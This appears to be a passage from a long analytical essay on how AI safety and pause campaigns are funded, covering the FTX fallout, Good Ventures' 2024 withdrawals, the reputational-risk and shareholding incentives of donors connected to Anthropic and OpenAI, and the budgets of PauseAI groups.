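People who had already received grants had to worry about clawbacks. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments a company made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month. It threatened legal action against those who didn't, but didn't mention the Future Fund specifically. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, but none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

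The largest recipients did have to pay. Effective Ventures was then the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. According to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, its British and American charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to all they had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures still decided to split into independent organisations, partly because the scandal had shown the drawbacks of housing so many projects together.

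Open Philanthropy had never taken FTX money, but its plans had taken that money into account. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and that the collapse cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic, which means that if the total funding available halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. The collapse was therefore a strong argument for Good Ventures to spend more on these risks, and Open Philanthropy did plan to roughly double its spending over a few years. But it also raised its bar for these grants, because it wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years.

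The collapse also ended Moskovitz's hope that other large donors would soon help fund the field. He later wrote that the field had seemed to be gaining multiple funders when FTX appeared, and that he "became quite fixated on this topic again" once FTX was gone. He added that having FTX as a second funder had never protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as another adherent of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

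When FTX's promises made money seem plentiful, Open Philanthropy made a grant to help Effective Ventures buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. The purchase became a symbol of hypocrisy and was easy to parody as an "effective altruist castle". As co-chief executive, Berger had not objected because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He later regretted this because the purchase harmed the reputations of many people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. He wanted a higher bar for grants that could look extravagant, but also warned that fear of bad publicity can stop an organisation from deciding anything.

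### The withdrawals of June 2024

Berger's letter also said that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. Good Ventures announced that June that it was withdrawing from some sub-causes. Habryka, replying to lukeprog, estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. By that estimate, the sub-causes it left, which made up under 5% of the total, received less than $30 million a year.

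Good Ventures stressed that it was not closing any whole programme and that the cuts came to less than 10% of any one focus area. It took responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and told the affected grantees that the cuts were not a judgement on the value of their work. It explained that each new cause took its leaders' time and energy, and that they had stretched themselves too thin. It expected to leave "significant opportunities for impact on the table".

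Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Grantees and forum commenters pieced together a partial list that included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, research on digital minds, and some work connected with the rationalist community around LessWrong. Some grantees relied heavily on this funding, though it was a small part of Good Ventures' budget. Grants for work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates had supported much of the think tank Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the think tank's insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

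### Moskovitz's own account

Moskovitz spent hours on the Effective Altruism Forum answering questions about the decision. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous (*Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, podcast page, 2025). Other anonymous people also took part, but the replies usually show which comments are his.

He objected repeatedly to the idea that he was only worried about public relations. Grants also took energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". One example was his anxiety about possible retribution for his national political work in 2024, which he put up with because he was convinced the work was worthwhile. He was less convinced that insects should get money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and he didn't want to keep putting energy into a question he had long considered without being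 persuaded. He said the areas he chose to leave were roughly those that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential".

His other main concern was responsibility. He couldn't know all the grantees, but he didn't think he could separate himself from what they did, "reputationally or otherwise". He had first tried to remove individual grants, but found that his impressions when a grant was made didn't predict well enough whether he would regret it. He didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to compensate for this. He preferred to give up some potential value, even from work that seemed positive in expectation, because he no longer wanted to be responsible for that work.

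This is partly a moral position, and it would hold even if the bad publicity were shown to be trivial. One forum user suggested that Moskovitz simply didn't want to keep funding things he didn't endorse. Moskovitz replied that this described some of his thinking but not all of it.

Reputation was clearly one of Moskovitz's reasons, but his position was less simple than a much-quoted exchange with Habryka makes it look, and the exchange is poor evidence that reputation was his main reason. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that could damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them. Moskovitz first answered that this was basically right, and that the costs also fell on the wider movement. For example, he worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming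 conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew his agreement because readers had taken it as a confession about public relations. He had understood the second half of Habryka's sentence to cover other kinds of cost, and Habryka said he had meant it broadly too.

### Habryka's criticism and the reversal

Habryka had lost funding himself, because Good Ventures' new limits excluded his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong. He accepted that Moskovitz had a right to protect his reputation, but thought the policy in effect blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, and would discourage people from following an argument wherever it led. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's impression of how staff felt, that his decisions were having a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it.

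In April 2025, Habryka said in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz had become more concerned about reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. Since then, he said, a project had needed to be good and *obviously* low-risk to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written reply, which the hosts read out at the end.

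In the original forum discussion, Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had described a milder change. He wrote that staff's grants had always had to pass a review and that staff would now face somewhat more constraints. When Habryka insisted that staff would lose a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants and that this was a huge shift, Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but called "huge" a matter of judgement. He therefore accepted that the donors' limits would exclude some grants his staff valued highly, and he and Habryka disagreed mostly about how many.

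Berger announced on 1 October 2025 that Good Ventures had relaxed its limits on digital minds and right-of-centre AI policy. It would judge the policy grants, and those in a couple of smaller areas, case by case for the time being. Berger didn't consider this a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors who could fund such projects. But the change shows that the limits weren't permanent judgements about the causes. The same proposal for digital minds research could have received a different answer that winter than in early 2025.

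### How one grant can affect the rest

The Wytham Abbey purchase suggests a simple model of reputational risk. Suppose a donor gives T dollars a year, and a grant has probability p of causing a scandal that makes all that giving less effective by a fraction f for one year. The expected cost is p × f × T. If a grant has a 1% chance of making $600 million of yearly giving 2% less effective, the expected cost is 0.01 × 0.02 × $600 million = $120,000, which adds 12% to the cost of a $1 million grant. The donor should still make the grant if it would do at least 12% more good than the least effective $1 million grant they would normally accept.

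The formula leaves out the size of the grant because a small grant can cause as much embarrassment as a large one. Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where many residents resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. The connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little.

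The table applies the same 1% risk of a 2% loss to different donors and grants. The smaller donor gives about as much as Tallinn's fund expected to distribute in its 2025 round, and a $200,000 grant is slightly more than PauseAI has spent in an average year.

| Donor's yearly giving | Size of grant | Expected reputational cost | Cost as share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $10 million | $120,000 | 1.2% |
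| $600 million | $1 million | $120,000 | 12% |
| $600 million | $200,000 | $120,000 | 60% |
| $35 million | $200,000 | $7,000 | 3.5% |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or f for any of these grants. If the model is roughly right, small and controversial groups are especially unattractive to a dominant funder, and a donor with less other giving to protect would risk much less by funding the same group. A scandal that lasted three years would triple every figure in the last two columns.

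The model leaves out the possibility that controversial grants help a donor's reputation. Habryka argued that unusual research had attracted other major donors to the field, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. In the example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attracting an extra $120 million for equally good work would offset the $120,000 cost. Moskovitz doubted that Open Philanthropy's unusual grants had been needed to attract these donors. He thought the movement had been getting less appealing to other funders, and that a different approach could have built a larger coalition. Neither had much evidence beyond personal impressions.

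Donors also find it hard to know which grants are risky. A forum user noted that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding, while the areas it had dropped had drawn little, with the possible exception of Wytham Abbey. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of criticism would remain but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. That view is reasonable if each extra area adds a little risk, but then avoiding bad press can't explain why he dropped those particular areas. His lack of conviction about them probably mattered more.

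### How a cost becomes a veto

An extra cost of 12% should stop only the weakest grants, but it can stop much better ones if the donor can't tell which grants are risky.

Suppose staff bring the donor five $1 million proposals, each of which would do as much good as $1.5 million spent on ordinary grants. Four carry the small risk described above, with an expected cost of $120,000 each. The fifth has a 10% chance of making the donor's other giving 5% less effective, an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.05 × $600 million = $3 million. If the donor could identify the fifth proposal, they would refuse it and fund the other four, gaining $380,000 on each. If the donor can't tell the proposals apart, the average expected cost is (0.8 × $120,000) + (0.2 × $3 million) = $696,000. That exceeds the $500,000 benefit over ordinary grants, so the donor does better by refusing all five.

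Staff who knew the applicants could solve this problem by explaining why four of the proposals were safe, but explanations take up the donor's attention, which Moskovitz said was scarce. When Habryka suggested that he evaluate Lightcone's work himself if he had the time, Moskovitz answered that time was "precisely the problem". His account therefore supports an important part of Habryka's claim, that the donor couldn't examine every doubtful case and so applied broad rules that excluded some good grants.

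Staff then have to guess where those lines are. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, described Good Ventures' limits on right-of-centre advocacy as "somewhat fuzzy" and said they might shift. He also thought that critics exaggerated them, since Good Ventures was still funding many people who worked with Republicans. But even a narrow limit can discourage work it doesn't formally exclude if outsiders don't know exactly where it is. Habryka suspected that staff's own judgement was affected too. He argued that Open Philanthropy needed to stay aligned with its main donor, so its estimates of cost-effectiveness would be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong views related to reputation. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect, because a grant that staff had learned to avoid would look the same as one they had honestly judged too weak.

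Donors may still be blamed for grants they let someone else choose. Moskovitz had once proposed giving an endowment to an independent regranter, so that he could tell critics he didn't control the later grants. His team told him this was naive, and the Boudin affair convinced him they were right. Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still be blamed for such grants, but favoured an endowment anyway because it would create a funder with its own judgement.

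### How much of this applies to protest?

The known withdrawals affected research, animal welfare and community institutions, but no protest groups. The separate limits on right-of-centre work concerned a political viewpoint. The link to protest is therefore an inference from the donors' general reasoning.

The inference is reasonable. A research institute chooses its employees, whereas a protest group usually lets anyone join a march and can't control what they say there. A donor who feels responsible for grantees he doesn't know would presumably feel uneasy about their volunteers too. Protest groups also tend to have small budgets, so in the model the reputational damage is large compared with the grant. If the group campaigns against AI companies, its funder may have to answer calls from people it wants to stay on good terms with.

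But Moskovitz put up with the stress of national politics because he believed in that work, and fear of criticism didn't stop Open Philanthropy from planning to spend more on catastrophic risks while journalists were questioning its influence on AI policy. By Moskovitz's own test, he would avoid protest only if he also had little conviction that it worked, and his comments on the withdrawals don't discuss protest. If he does doubt that protest works, that alone could explain a refusal to fund it.

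The FTX scandal can't explain why the field began with so little outside work, because Open Philanthropy had favoured research and expert policy work for years before the Future Fund existed. Concern about reputation could help to explain why funding didn't move towards outside work once pause groups had formed. But Open Philanthropy refused Elmore's pause proposal in 2023, possibly before the change that Habryka dates to mid-2023 at the earliest.

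The closest direct evidence is that the Center for AI Policy was refused funding and that the Long-Term Future Fund was cautious about its host charity's reputation. Neither case involved a protest.

Violence or threats by an anti-AI activist would be a stronger test of the theory, because one person's act could damage the reputations of every group that campaigns against the same companies, and of their donors. Good Ventures didn't mention this danger when it announced its withdrawals, nor did Moskovitz when he defended them or Berger when he announced the partial reversal in October 2025. Evidence that violence or threats affected funding would have to come from a donor that was already paying for public campaigns and then cut a grant, or added conditions to one, after an attack or threat in 2025 or 2026. A donor that had never funded protest could cite the same incident as a reason to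 stay away, but its grants would look the same as before.

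## Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some of the donors best able to pay for campaigns against AI companies own shares in those companies, or have moved such shares into nonprofits. If a campaign won strict regulation and share prices fell, these donors would have less to give away, even if nobody connected them with the campaign. The sums involved became clearer in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

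### Who owns what

Anthropic's founders have made the largest pledge. Its seven co-founders own about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company, according to the holdings in its filing, added up in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That portion is worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledges aren't legally binding and that the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much or to whom. These figures leave out Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since it started, because the filing doesn't count him as a co-founder or disclose his stake.

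Anthropic itself could also become a major funder. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that Anthropic owns and that holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of Anthropic. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could mix different kinds of giving, and promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the filing, Anthropic's board will decide who gets the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The board may also add up to 2% of the company each time the share price settles 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offering price.

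Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic early, and Moskovitz served as a nonvoting observer on its board. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that they had moved their $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest the returns. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article that dates the transfer to early 2025 and values the stake at billions of dollars today. A spokesman told the newspaper that the couple didn't want to profit personally from selling the shares. He wouldn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it still holds the shares or who chooses its grants.

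Tallinn was another of Anthropic's first investors, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that the investment has made him a billionaire.

The OpenAI Foundation is in a different position because it controls the company whose shares it owns. In September 2025, OpenAI's chair said that the nonprofit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). By June 2026, the stake was about 26% of OpenAI, or roughly $220 billion, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). That figure is consistent with the company's $852 billion valuation in March 2026.

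### How Anthropic matches staff gifts

Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for every one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. One employee has said publicly that the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later employee's. An early employee with $10 million of shares could therefore pledge $5 million and Anthropic would add $15 million, giving charities $20 million. A newer employee with $4 million could pledge $1 million, which the match would double to $2 million.

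About half the staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. The average match would be $2.30 per dollar, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the higher rate. The scheme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner. Anthropic pays in new shares, which Weinberg describes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* as a cost to its other shareholders.

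Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The founders' pledge comes to about 8% of the company and the Public Benefit Fund to 5%. TechCrunch estimates that staff pledges and the match add a little under 5%. These add up to about 18%, so TechCrunch's estimate may be too low.

Staff pledges seem firmer than the founders'. The same employee described a legally binding commitment to give half of their shares to 501(c)(3) charities, and later wondered whether this had been a mistake, because political gifts might do more good. The restriction rules out grants to 501(c)(4) lobbying groups but allows grants to charities that hold lawful protests.

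Very little of this money can move yet. Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the offering before they can sell, which takes them to the middle of May 2027, although good timing of the company's results could bring that forward. The founders face a wait of up to a year for some of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring either. Some staff do have cash already, since Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

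Charities that receive the shares will get money but little influence over Anthropic. Anthropic matches employees' gifts with Class N stock, which carries no vote, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds but still votes them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the agreements giving him the votes of two charitable shareholders are irrevocable. A charity in that position couldn't use its shares to press Anthropic to slow down.

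### What a successful campaign could cost a donor

Suppose a donor has pledged shares worth $1 billion, and a campaign would add one percentage point to the chance of a rule that cuts the shares' value by 20%. If the campaign goes ahead, the donor can expect to have 0.01 × 0.20 × $1 billion = $2 million less to give. Even an unselfish donor who gives every dollar to malaria nets and AI safety research can expect to fund $2 million less of that work.

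This is why Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer solves only part of the problem. They can no longer gain personally from a higher share price, but the nonprofit can, and they presumably care how it spends the money. Their incentive would disappear only if the nonprofit sold the shares or if they did not care how it spent the money.

The table applies the same assumptions to the larger holdings, using the offering price for Anthropic's shares.

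| Money for giving | Approximate value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each $1 billion held by an investor | $1 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic staff pledges and the match | $66 billion | $133 million |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $141 million |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | $224 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $440 million |

If a campaign raised the chance of such a rule by one percentage point, the OpenAI Foundation's expected loss would be larger than the $250 million that Manifund expected it to give for AI safety in 2026. But a campaign that could do this would be extraordinarily powerful. If a small pause group raised the chance by a hundredth of a point, the donor with $1 billion would expect to lose $20,000, which is small compared with a $200,000 grant.

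Regulation could also help some shareholders. A rule requiring expensive safety checks that Anthropic already carries out might hurt its competitors more and raise Anthropic's share price. The incentive therefore works against campaigns for a pause much more clearly than against campaigns for safety standards.

An altruistic donor should still fund the campaign if the rule would reduce risk enough. Suppose the donor's other grants lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million for every $100,000. The $2 million loss and a $200,000 grant to the campaign add up to $2.2 million, which could otherwise have lowered that chance by 22 in a million. The campaign is worth funding if it does better than that. If the grant raises the campaign's chance of success by one percentage point, the rule itself would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.22 percentage points, since 0.01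 × 0.0022 = 22 in a million.

Without shares, the donor would need the rule to lower the risk by only 0.02 points. The shares therefore change the decision only for someone whose estimate falls between 0.02 and 0.22 points. A donor who thinks strict regulation would cut the risk by several points should fund the campaign anyway, and one who thinks it would increase the risk should refuse even without shares. The upper limit of 0.22 points depends heavily on the $100,000 figure, which is invented. If the other grants were ten times as effective, the rule would have to lower the risk by more than 2 points to justify the loss.

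The calculation also assumes that the donor's last dollar does as much good as the first, which can't be true of $112 billion. Under the logarithmic returns that Open Philanthropy assumes by default, losing a fifth of all the money for a cause does the same damage whether the cause started with $1 billion or $100 billion. The important figure is then the fraction of the cause's funding that depends on AI shares.

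Selling the shares removes the direct incentive, because a later fall in the price no longer affects the donor's money, and selling half of them halves the incentive. But most Anthropic staff can't sell until 2027. An employee who helps colleagues plan their giving has said that many of those able to sell earlier used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, which increased their exposure.

Selling their shares may not remove donors' stake in Anthropic's success if they care how much their colleagues can give. The employee with the binding pledge pointed out that other staff with similar aims own vastly more shares, so one person's holding adds little to that person's altruistic reasons for wanting Anthropic to do well. By the same logic, a grantmaker who has never owned shares but expects to advise Anthropic's donors would have something to lose if the company did badly.

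### Protection, belief and social circles

A shareholder might refuse to fund a campaign against AI companies to protect the company they hold shares in. But they may also believe that the company makes the world safer, or have absorbed the views of friends who work there.

There is little evidence that individual donors deliberately protect the AI companies whose shares they own. Elmore's charge that Open Philanthropy served Anthropic's interests is an inference about motive. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, The New York Times published a statement from Moskovitz that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Making a statement takes much less commitment than making a grant, but publishing this one that day would be odd for someone trying to protect the share price.

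Deliberate protection of a company is easier to imagine when that company controls the money. Anthropic's directors decide how the Public Benefit Fund spends its shares, and they also have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. Whatever they privately think of protest, they would probably not fund a campaign to stop Anthropic training new models. Such campaigns would then get nothing from the fund's shares, which are worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

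Sincere belief is a simpler explanation than financial interest for why many individual donors reject pause campaigns. People who joined or invested in Anthropic mostly did so because they thought it was good to have a safety-minded company among the leaders. Anyone who thinks so has a reason to reject a pause campaign, even if they own no shares. Holden Karnofsky, a former leader of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the writing of the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. Transformer quotes him arguing for helping companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning, and one forum user predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

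The employee with the binding pledge said that equity hardly influences their decisions at work and doesn't come to mind when they argue internally for changes that would cost Anthropic money. Another participant in the discussion replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical.

A second employee, who was about to start work on how Anthropic's models should behave, conceded that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares anyway, partly to give money away and partly for security and family. This person intended to keep personal spending low enough to cope if the shares lost value. Critics thought people who judge whether a model is safe should refuse equity, because finding a model unsafe could cost them a fortune. Both employees' statements sound honest, but these two people chose to discuss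 the problem in public and may not be typical of a staff of 5,300.

The first employee thought that friends, colleagues and a secure, respected job distort judgement far more than shares do. The social ties are close. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky has written that many of Anthropic's staff are socially integrated into the AI safety community.

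Social closeness can also expose Anthropic's staff to criticism. They meet people who want to shut the company down at the same conferences and forums, and the discussion about equity happened because critics could put hard questions to employees directly. Social ties also can't explain why some insiders get money and others don't, since Habryka belongs to the same community and Good Ventures still stopped funding his organisation.

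Future grants could help distinguish between these explanations. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic could readily fund a campaign against OpenAI. A donor who believed in safety-minded companies would probably refuse to fund any campaign for a general halt, but might support strict rules that such companies could meet. If friendship mattered most, donors would favour people they knew, whatever kind of work they did, and an unknown researcher would have as much trouble getting funding as an unknown organiser.

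### Shareholders who fund critics

Tallinn is the clearest example of a shareholder who funds groups hostile to AI companies. His Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.607 million in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, despite its call for a halt, and had earlier supported the Center for AI Policy. If Tallinn's stake is worth around $1 billion, a campaign that raised the chance of a 20% fall in its value by one percentage point would reduce his expected future giving by about $2 million, more than the institute's grant. He evidently thought the risk worth taking, or doubted that the institute would have that much effect.

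Tallinn's grants show that someone can own Anthropic shares and still fund the company's opponents. But he is only one donor, and his procedure is unusually open to divisive groups, so we can't generalize from him to other shareholders.

Coefficient Giving's record is mixed. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient in an article about whether Anthropic's wealth would make safety groups less willing to criticise the company. Muehlhauser's list of critical statements by staff and grantees also suggests that taking a grant doesn't stop people from speaking critically. But Coefficient hasn't shown the same willingness to fund organisers of large protests outside Anthropic's office as it has to fund journalists who criticise the company.

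Owning shares may have strengthened funders' preference for inside work, but it probably didn't create it. Open Philanthropy already favoured research before Anthropic existed, and a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which isn't known to have held a stake in any AI company, was also doubtful about political advocacy.

Gifts by AI company staff to pause groups would be better evidence, because staff have both the shares and the social ties. These gifts could easily stay hidden, because a donor-advised fund can pass on money without naming the donor. Political donations are easier to see. By March 2026, Transformer had counted $401,250 from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four candidates, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. So at least some staff will support politicians who want to regulate their employer, but it is unclear whether any would pay for a march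 calling for it to be closed.

### Rules for handling the conflict

Some nonprofits deal with the problem by refusing certain donations. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it usually sets tighter limits than these and has turned down gifts to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI and doesn't currently take personal gifts from their employees.

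Tarbell's published rule is stricter about ordinary staff, while METR's also covers the people on the other side of a safety negotiation, whoever employs them. Neither rule, as stated, covers early investors. Moskovitz isn't an Anthropic employee, so his money can reach Tarbell through Coefficient even though his Anthropic stake would be worth billions. A rule aimed at the incentive would cover any donor whose future giving depends on an AI company's share price.

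Other groups accept more of the risk. Epoch AI takes money from leading AI companies, and Transformer found no published policies from the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on gifts from those companies' staff. An advocacy group may need such a policy less than an evaluator does, because nobody relies on it for a neutral verdict. It could still lose credibility if the public saw it as a front for Anthropic's shareholders, as one commenter quoted by Transformer warned.

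Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company, and the trustees who elect most of its board must be financially disinterested too. But Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kind of nonprofits that might do those reviews. A reviewer that owned no shares but got half its budget from shareholders would meet a narrow reading of the rule and still depend on Anthropic's success.

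Donors and grantmakers can also adopt safeguards, the simplest of which is recusal, where someone who has shares in an AI company, or a spouse working at one, takes no part in a decision. This works for one grant investigator among many, but not when the conflicted person owns the money, because nobody has authority over the donor. Moskovitz could hand the decision to an independent regranter, but he has rejected that idea for other reasons.

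Disclosure is easier. Transformer's article states which of the funders it discusses have given money to its publisher, so readers can allow for possible bias. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and the secrecy around Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit prevents even this check.

Divestment is the strongest response to the conflict of interest, but it can be very expensive. Investors in Anthropic's funding round in May and June 2026 paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. A donor who sold $1 billion of shares at that price would have missed a gain of about $409 million by the November offering. That donor couldn't have known the price would rise, and might have earned a good return elsewhere. The stock can also fall quickly, and it lost nearly 10% in the two trading days after its debut. A foundation that needs to pay its grantees next year may therefore have good reason to sell some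 shares, even apart from the conflict of interest.

### What the money has paid for so far

The first gifts offer almost no evidence about funding for protest. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the first $500,000 going to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. It has also committed $200 million to work on the effects of AI on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help them use AI. All of this is company money, and none of it pays for pressure on AI developers. Anthropic's political gifts to Public First Action reached $40 million in 2026.

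Much of the founders' and employees' money may go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard describes charities for global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare preparing for gifts from Anthropic staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will soon give to a government savings programme for children. In March 2026, Transformer predicted that the AI safety share would favour evaluations, alignment research and practical policy work, and that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would get little of it. Most of the donors still can't give away most of their shares.

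A few dissenting donors could greatly increase funding for pause groups. Staff pledges and the match come to about $66 billion at the offering price. If one dollar in a thousand went to pause groups, they would get $66 million, more than 330 times what PauseAI has spent in an average year. Thousands of employees choosing for themselves would include some with unusual views, and protest groups need a dominant funder's approval only while that funder has most of the money.

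But these donors may not choose which groups to fund themselves. People with demanding jobs and sudden wealth have good reasons to hire an adviser, and Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. Berger said in July that he didn't expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" in the coming growth. But an employee who gives through Coefficient's AI fund would leave the choice between a laboratory and a protest group to the same grantmakers as before.

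## Who pays for pause campaigns and other public advocacy

Most AI company staff can't give away most of their shares before 2027, so pause campaigns have had to find money elsewhere. The groups that organise protests have each operated on a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Other organisations that want to stop the race to superintelligence but work mostly through the media and meetings with politicians have raised far more, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Election campaigns for AI regulation have raised even more.

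### The protest groups

PauseAI had raised about €715,000 by December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI — annual-revenue*. The Future of Life Institute reportedly gave €422,961 of this, or about 59%, in 2025. PauseAI doesn't appear in the institute's *2025 Grants*, but that list covers only some of the year's grants.

At recent exchange rates, €715,000 is roughly $800,000, more than the $600,000 that PauseAI gave as the upper limit of its budget since 2023. Both figures can be right if the first is income and the second is spending. PauseAI would then have had at least $200,000 left in June 2026, when da Rui and Fournes warned that its money would run out in October. Spending $200,000 in four months is $50,000 a month, twice the $25,000 they said PauseAI needed to survive. That is plausible because PauseAI had recently hired an executive team and several country organisers. Its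 first annual accounts, for February 2024 to December 2025, would show how much it had in reserve.

PauseAI outlasted its October deadline. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that it drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November. It's unclear whether a new donor rescued the group or it cut costs. Volunteers and national chapters can organise a march without much central money, so the rally doesn't prove that PauseAI's finances had recovered. But turnout was more than three times its February record of 300, even though the group had been short of money for months. Public alarm about AI probably did more than PauseAI's budget to bring people out.

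PauseAI's national chapters also have money problems. The organisation is becoming a federation whose chapters raise their own funds. Miller, writing for PauseAI UK, put the chapter's costs at around £100,000 a year, all of which the central organisation had paid so far. That support was due to end in June 2026, and the chapter had no replacement funding. In the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, a reader asked whether the chapter therefore had a month to raise £25,000, about a quarter of its annual costs.

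PauseAI France is in a better financial position, with more than 100 paying members and staff on its own payroll. Membership fees could eventually end other chapters' reliance on large donors, but they would need many more members. The central organisation needs $300,000 a year to survive, which 2,500 people could cover at $10 a month each. That number isn't unrealistic, since PauseAI has thousands of supporters and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month, but most of them don't pay yet.

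PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own donors. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, Holly Elmore recalls starting with individual donations and a personal grant from Lightspeed Grants, which mainly distributed Jaan Tallinn's money. Manifund then became the group's fiscal sponsor and shared its charitable status, so Elmore could approach foundations while PauseAI US waited for charitable status of its own. The group's revenue in 2024 was $288,319.

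In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US for public awareness and community engagement (*PauseAI US*, 2026), about 45% of the group's projected budget for the year. The group's appeals to small donors can bring in much less. One, for software to help supporters phone Congress, had raised $6,375 of its $10,000 goal from nine people, according to PauseAI US.

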